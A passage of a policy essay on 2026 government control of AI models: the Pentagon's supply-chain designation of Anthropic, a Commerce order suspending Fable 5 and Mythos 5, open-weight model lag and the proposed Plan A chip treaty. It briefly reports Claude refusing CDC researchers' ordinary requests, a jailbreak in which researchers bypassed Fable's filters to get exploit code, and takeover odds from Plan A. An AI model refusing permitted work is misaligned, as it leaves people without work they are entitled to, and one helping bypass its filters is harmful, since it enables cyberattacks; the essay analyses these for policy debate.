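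The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Commanders would not want to do that during a battle. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates dangerous uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to switch suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

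On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military can't do without it.

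Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have barred an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude even to answer letters from airlines.

### Two statutes and two rulings

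Hegseth's formal notices followed on 3 March. They made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
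| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 because it feared sabotage of military computer systems. The statute lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from certain national-security systems, but it doesn't let him order a boycott. He must first consult his officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would reasonably work, and notify Congress.

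The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an e-mail about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

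The D.C. Circuit considered much the same facts under the broader statute and ruled for the government. In April it had refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court in that order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI during a war. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government enforced all its measures.

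In September the majority read the statute's words "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without any bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority found it enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the notice the statute requires, because it thought notice would have changed nothing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought this statute required malicious intent as well, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

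The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin had given this history much less weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to what appears to be the same operation.

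The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, prompted the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since it made accepting the term the condition and came two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Amodei had been stating his views publicly since January, and Michael's memo cited the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for the boycott, because keeping Claude out of a contractor's civilian work did nothing to protect military systems.

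Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can make contractors remove Claude from their Pentagon work but cannot make them stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

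National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that, after the ruling, the government could use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic had refused the two uses that should most worry people who fear permanent tyranny. One company's refusal is weak protection against tyranny. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The designation weakens this protection further, because the next company will know that refusing can lead to the same treatment.

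### How access to a hosted model became an export

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, which has filters that block dangerous requests, was available to anyone. Anthropic offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

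This can be called an export control even though Anthropic kept the weights on servers and customers received only answers. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If a chip designer in California shows restricted blueprints to a French colleague, she has exported them to France.

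The deemed-export rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers fairly well, because they may work with the model's code and weights, but it fits customers badly, because they see neither. To cover customers, the government would have to argue that using the model, or reading its answers, transfers controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's authority over remote access to chips is doubtful, as explained earlier, and its authority over remote access to a model seems no stronger.

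The Bureau can require a licence for one company's product by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without making a general rule. The order to Anthropic was probably something similar, since The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes it as a licence requirement. According to the law-firm article, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Anthropic complied and did not sue, but Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

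According to the same article, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, until 6:51 p.m. Anthropic mentions no deadline in its statements and describes the order as taking effect immediately. Either way, the company had no time to build a nationality check. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian student in Boston. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship, which suggests that a future order might cut off only foreigners, though this would require checking every user's identity.

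Reports disagree about how long the suspension lasted and which models it covered. The order applied to both Fable and Mythos 5 for 18 days, from 12 June until the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, and counting both 12 June and 1 July gives the 20 days that some critics cite. Business Standard reported that Mythos 5 remained restricted after Fable's release. The export order no longer applied to Mythos, but access was still restricted in practice because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos after the government approved this on 26 June.

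### How strong was the security case?

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. If the bypass had unlocked all of those abilities, anyone with a Fable subscription could have used them to attack a hospital or a bank. Officials who hear of a bypass three days after a model's release cannot know at once which abilities it unlocks. The best argument for the order is that a short suspension does less harm than a wave of cyberattacks.

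The evidence that came out later justifies little more than a brief precaution. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, foreign attackers lost nothing when Fable became unavailable. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

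Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it. But the government has not published contrary evidence, and its letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger. The Commerce Department also let the same model return after 18 days with an improved filter, so officials presumably came to think the problem was fixable.

The order was also a poor fit for the danger it was meant to address. A bypass works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept using the flawed model while British companies lost access to it. Mythos 5 didn't depend on Fable's filters, and only trusted partners had it. The order probably took this form because export law let officials exclude foreigners, while no statute clearly let them withdraw a dangerous model from everyone.

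### The terms on which access returned

Before the models came back, Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. The company says it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
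- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of compute for joint research with the government.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it isn't clear which of them the government demanded. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic had made security commitments before officials dropped the licence requirement. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a word that could cover much more than fixing a bypass.

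Early testing is a sensible precaution, and Anthropic had already worked with the American and British governments to test Fable before its release. But a company whose main product has just been switched off is in a poor position to refuse government requests. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a formally voluntary review of new models. After the order, every developer knew that a company that displeased the reviewers might have its product switched off too.

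### Two readings of the same events

Opponents of state control see a government that wants unrestricted AI for itself while restricting everyone else. In the spring it tried to force Anthropic to permit any lawful military use of its models. In the summer it took the company's newest models away from the public without publishing its reasons. The National Security Agency had reportedly started using an earlier Mythos model while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials could issue the export order without publishing reasons or a threshold, and that there is no way to appeal.

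The complaint about appeals is slightly overstated, since Legion did go to court and constitutional claims remain possible. But export law exempts most licensing decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of agencies, so a challenger has far fewer legal grounds than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Michael, now vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has also effectively described de facto licensing. The Cato essay reports him saying that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

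Some critics go further and say the June order was revenge for the dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Ball also thought it absurd to allow sales of advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain. Revenge is plausible but unproven. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request makes revenge less likely, though it fits the broader charge that the government wants to decide who gets the best models.

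Supporters of regulation think the episode shows what happens without a proper statute. Anthropic partly agrees. On the night of the order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A statute could define which models are dangerous enough to stop, make officials show the developer their evidence, and require a quick decision that a court can review. The lack of similar safeguards in the encryption rules of the 1990s troubled Judge Fletcher.

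These supporters also point out that Anthropic was already controlling access. In April it decided that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for the public, and chose a few dozen organisations to receive it. A bank that wasn't among them had to wait for better tools against hackers, and no voter or judge had any say. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic's caution may well have been right, but it is strange to object to officials choosing who may use a dangerous model and not to a chief executive doing so.

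Anthropic could withhold only its own model, and a bank could look for another supplier. But the government can restrict every American developer, so its mistakes or abuses do more damage and are harder to escape.

### Would a statute have helped?

The two readings are mostly compatible. Officials can abuse a power because no law clearly defines when they may use it, and a private company can have too much power at the same time. The two sides do disagree about whether a new statute would restrain officials or give them another power to abuse.

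The Pentagon cases give some support to each side. Lin struck down the designation under a statute with a narrow definition and a list of required steps. Two judges let the Pentagon use a second, more broadly worded statute against a company that had openly refused a contract term, and they excused the missing notice. So a statute can protect a developer, but vague wording and lenient judges can remove most of that protection.

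A court ruling can also come too late to help a developer much. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction from Lin 17 days later, which is fast for a court. At the same pace, a suit over Fable filed on the day of the order would have won an injunction on 29 June, one day before the government lifted the order. By then the government would have had nearly all the bargaining power that a suspension could give it. Developers would therefore be better protected by a law that makes officials give reasons before they act, with an exception for real emergencies that expires within days unless a court extends it.

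A new licensing law would also do little against this kind of pressure if it left the old powers in place, because officials who failed to meet its standard of evidence could send another export letter instead. Supporters who want to replace improvised control with law should therefore want Congress to limit the use of export powers on hosted models in the same bill. Opponents would have good reason to support that limit even if they reject the licence.

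The hosted model proved very easy to control. In the 1990s the government investigated Phil Zimmermann for years but never removed PGP from circulation. In June 2026 one letter on a Friday evening was enough to remove Fable from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Hosted models are therefore more practical to regulate than the history of encryption suggests, but bad orders also take effect quickly.

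## Open-weight models that no licence can recall

The Commerce Department could remove Fable in an evening because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. If Anthropic had published them, the same order would have achieved very little. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, refuse requests, fix weak safeguards or withdraw it.

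Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are published, as Llama 2 Chat showed. When AISI tested recent open models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. So a government that wants to control an open-weight model has to act before publication, and how much time it has depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

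That test sets a low bar for open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Open models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, though its data are imperfect.

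AISI measured only cyber ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models therefore lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

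AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it used only a few simulated networks, and none had active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results may slightly understate their abilities. The results do not cover biology.

They also do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Seven months could therefore be an underestimate for the newest cyber abilities.

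### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks without expert help, and its developer offers it only to vetted defenders. If an open model catches up in four to seven months, the restriction delays public access to this ability by the same period, compared with an immediate, unfiltered release. The restriction adds less protection if filters on a public version would have stopped most attackers anyway.

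Defenders might spend the first 30 days using the model to find flaws in hospital software and the next 30 writing and testing repairs, which would be ready in early March. A hospital that installs the repairs within eight weeks is protected from those flaws even if the lag is only four months. If installation takes six months, the hospital is exposed until early September, for four months with the shorter lag or one month with the longer.

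Anthropic tried to buy this kind of time by restricting Mythos Preview in April. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. That would have given defenders until between September and November.

The same delay would help defenders less against an engineered pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a software fix and they might not know which pathogen to prepare for. Nobody has measured the lag for biology the way AISI has for hacking.

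The restriction may itself lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and said that distillation was common in both countries. If imitators do depend on distillation, keeping a closed model from the public also slows them down, so the measured lag would understate the delay a restriction causes.

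Restricting each new model would give defenders a new head start. This is a good reason to temporarily restrict the most dangerous models, provided that defenders get access and use it. If they don't, the restriction only postpones the attacks.

### Open weights as a check on power

Neither a developer nor a government can easily take back a model that people have downloaded. Those people can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and continue using the same version even if the developer changes or retires it. An 18-day suspension like Fable's would not affect them.

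Open models also limit what closed companies can charge and forbid. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic has made its money. A customer whom Anthropic refuses can therefore use one of these models instead. This supports Howard's argument that restricting who may have the full model creates an imbalance of power.

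Open release makes every other access rule temporary. A licence to use a hosted model, a nationality check or a list of approved customers can keep a capability from people only until an open model has it too. If nine developers hold back and the tenth publishes, the nine have only delayed access. Attackers already use open models. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

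Both arguments depend on people being able to run the models they download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. If each parameter is stored in four bits, a compact format, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips, and a practical system might use 24. At $30,000 each, 24 chips would cost $720,000, excluding other equipment. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $52,000 a month.

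A university, a large newspaper or a criminal gang could afford that and share the system among many users, but a household could not. Few people need their own system, though, because they can pay a hosting company for the work they want done. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated networks would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed Claude models.

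Someone who rents an open model this way again depends on a company that can log and refuse requests, and that a government can pressure. But many companies in many countries can offer the same model, so a government would have to pressure nearly all of them.

Smaller models avoid the problem but are less capable. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes in the same format, so it fits on a powerful gaming computer. Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model that size, a score of about 145, roughly level with Anthropic's best model of August 2025, while GPT-5.5 scores 158. A home user could therefore have a useful assistant that no one can switch off, but not one close to the frontier.

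Open weights are a fairly strong check on AI companies because they give customers an alternative. They are a weaker check on a powerful state. A government with 100,000 H100s could run about 4,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once, while a university with 24 chips could run one. The government could also control who buys more chips. The American rule on rented chips has a threshold of about 750 H100s, so it would not cover a 24-chip system, but a government could set a lower threshold.

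### Beijing's choice

Most of the leading open models come from China, so anyone who relies on them as a check on the US government or on Anthropic also relies on the Chinese government to let Chinese companies publish them. News reports in July 2026 said the Chinese government was considering limits on exports of the country's best models, and on 16 October it proposed some.

The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

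- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure, which could be overall performance, safety or even how much people use it.

The parameter test currently matters most, but developers can design around it. The ranking test is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any successful model.

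How a company supplies its model abroad matters as much as the model's size. The table is based on the ministry's explanations, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* report them.

| Way of supplying a covered model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app or online service | No control |
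| The Chinese developer runs it on its own servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| A foreign company installs it on its servers | Export that needs a licence |
| The weights are already public | Exempt |
| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence promised for open-source work |

The Chinese draft controls the transfer of the model itself but not the use of a hosted model. This is almost the reverse of the American order on Fable, which treated use of a hosted model as an export.

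The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while encouraging open-source development. An automatic licence would let an export go ahead once the developer had registered it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the ministry keeps that promise, the draft would mainly let officials know what developers are about to publish. But it would also give officials a procedure they could later use to refuse permission. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

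The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But one part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts licensing model weights to foreigners as one such transfer. It is less clear whether a company must register before it posts weights for anyone to download.

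Companies have become more cautious too. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models. Alibaba may also have withheld the weights to earn more from its best model. Z.AI acted earlier, warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. This gave them some of the preparation time that a restricted release is supposed to provide.

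Removing dangerous material from the training data probably lasts better than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who disables the safeguards can extract less from the model. Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI told the reporters that the method is a good compromise but can't eliminate the risk.

### Washington's hesitation

The United States has debated restricting Chinese open models but has not adopted a general ban. Even the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 applied only to certain closed weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, but other officials blocked them.

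Kimi K3 revived the idea. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected that open models speed up innovation and help defenders. The administration then backed off and focused on making American models more competitive. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Chinese developers still feared a ban in mid-November.

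Another option was an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. No careful company could give such a guarantee, so the order might work as a ban. Most American users lack the hardware to run the largest models themselves, so it would cut them off from those models, but it would not affect a foreign hacker with his own chips. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, expects officials to discourage the use of Chinese models through warnings and legal uncertainty instead. He cautions in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* that scaring off the big cloud companies would only send start-ups to less reputable ones.

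A ban on hosting open-weight models wouldn't stop anyone from publishing them, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can bind the other's developers on its own. The ban on new open-weight models in Plan A, a proposed treaty between the two countries on chips, would therefore need both governments to take part.

### Weights and printed guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department soon had it take the files down, under the same arms-export rules that had covered Phil Karn's floppy disk. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, by the group's count, and copies stayed online elsewhere.

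Published weights resemble the pistol files in that an order to the publisher does not affect copies other people already have. Both also need hardware before they can do harm, but here the comparison weakens, because a 3D printer is cheap while the chips needed to run Kimi K3 are expensive and scarce. A government therefore has a better chance of limiting who runs the largest models than of limiting who prints guns.

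Suppressing Kimi K3 would also cost the public far more than suppressing the pistol files, because the model has so many peaceful uses.

Pistol designs and model weights also age differently. A ten-year-old pistol design still makes a working pistol, but an old model becomes less dangerous to computer networks as defenders with newer models repair the flaws it can find. For hacking, then, the inability to recall published weights matters most in the first months. If the weights could help someone make a pathogen, they would stay dangerous for much longer.

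## Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese treaty on chips

Plan A, published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, is probably the most detailed account of how the United States and China might agree to control AI together. The group is an American nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how a race between the two countries towards superintelligence could get out of control. Plan A's six authors include Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

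The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story in which a treaty signed in 2029 delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan the group knows of.

### How the treaty would work

The story has seven main steps, which Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, and Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, describe between them:

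1. **Declaration.** Large owners of chips, and the factories that supply them, publish their big purchases and sales. The duty first covers companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning as much compute as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Within a year it reaches every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
2. **Pause.** All new training stops. Companies can go on running existing models, which engineers call inference, while devices in the data centres check that nobody is training.
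3. **Registration.** Chip factories, their customers and data centres register with their governments and accept inspections. Nobody may resell chips without permission. The chips go into secure, licensed data centres that both powers can audit.
4. **Remote halting.** Either the United States or China can stop the chips. The authors want to build this into the chips with cryptography, and would use cruder switches until the technology is ready.
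5. **Public research.** Training resumes in 2030, but companies must publish their methods and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
6. **A rising ceiling.** The two countries raise the limit on AI capability together. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they pause. They spend the next five years learning how to make stronger systems safe.
7. **No new open weights.** From 2030 companies may not train new open-weight models, though nobody hunts for copies of old ones.

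Other countries join the agreement in return for a share of the benefits. Each country regulates its own companies, so the plan has no global regulator, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours.

The authors expect each side to become confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its compute. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts their estimate slightly differently, at 98.5% of existing chips traced. Even 1% would be a lot by today's standards. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the world has 280 million, and 1% is 2.8 million. That would fill 140 of the 20,000-chip clusters described earlier, although by 2029 frontier models would be far beyond what one such cluster can train. One author estimates that a secret project would have about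 a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the treaty.

Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't simply stop AI for 50 years. Arms agreements tend to break down. Russia and the United States kept their nuclear treaties for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A pause that long would also give a hidden project more time to succeed, and training would eventually become cheap enough to hide. The signatories therefore have to use the time the treaty gives them.

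### The authors' odds

Five of the authors estimated how likely each of several policies is to happen. One of them, Eli Lifland, also estimated how each would turn out if governments attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports the figures:

| Policy | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
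| Plan B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| Plan C: the leading laboratory spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past cases, and Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely the plan is to be adopted, according to Lawfare. The group has meanwhile been lobbying. It published ideas for domestic regulation in August and a one-page summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

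The treaty might also fail after governments adopt it. In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a co-author of Plan A estimated a chance of around 10% that a secret project would build AI at the level of top experts before 2040 without being detected, and a chance of about 50% that the treaty would dissolve or seriously degrade in that time. At those odds, what happens after a collapse matters nearly as much as what happens under the agreement.

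### How control might disperse power

Plan A claims that its compute controls would spread power, whereas opponents of such controls usually assume that they concentrate it. It predicts that without a treaty, a few laboratories in one or two countries would race, the leader's AI would speed up its own research, and the others would never catch up. The treaty would make the leader wait at the ceiling and publish its methods. Its competitors could then copy them, and countries that join would receive some of the compute they need to do so.

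Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least 25% of the leading company's compute. If the ten include the leader and the other nine have exactly 25% each, the leader has about 31% of the group's compute (1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25)). If one company refuses a customer, the customer can try nine others, under several governments.

Plan A would spread the ability to build AI, which would be much better than one company or one president controlling the only superintelligence. But it would concentrate the power to stop AI in the American and Chinese governments. A Brazilian company with a quarter of the leader's compute would still run on chips that Washington or Beijing could switch off.

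For individuals, published research is also a poor substitute for published weights. A university with 24 H100s can run Kimi K3, but it couldn't train an equivalent model from a description of the method. So the plan mostly protects companies and middle-sized countries against the leader, and does less for citizens who want a model that no one can take away.

Alexander replies that open weights may disappear anyway. The latest open models cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies will give away models that cost $10 billion in 2030. Still, he considers the ban a real drawback, and he is less confident than the authors that open research would make up for it. A less idealistic government might ban open weights without requiring anyone to publish their methods. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he expects them to obey such an order from the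 United States.

### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Many critics said tracking all AI chips would require a global surveillance state. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, mainly by comparing chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make Xanax register with the American government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies do too, and they must also guard their stock and record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14. Doctors and patients face paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but the system hasn't turned America into a dictatorship.

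He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that the industry would go from the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. Chip prices might rise by a few percent, but the price of a given amount of computing power already falls 30% a year. He also points out that the American chip rule of January 2026 introduced several such checks and that hardly anyone called it tyranny.

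Plan A would exempt today's phones and laptops. It estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government could not do secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might tax the devices or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that point in the mid-2030s if current growth rates continue.

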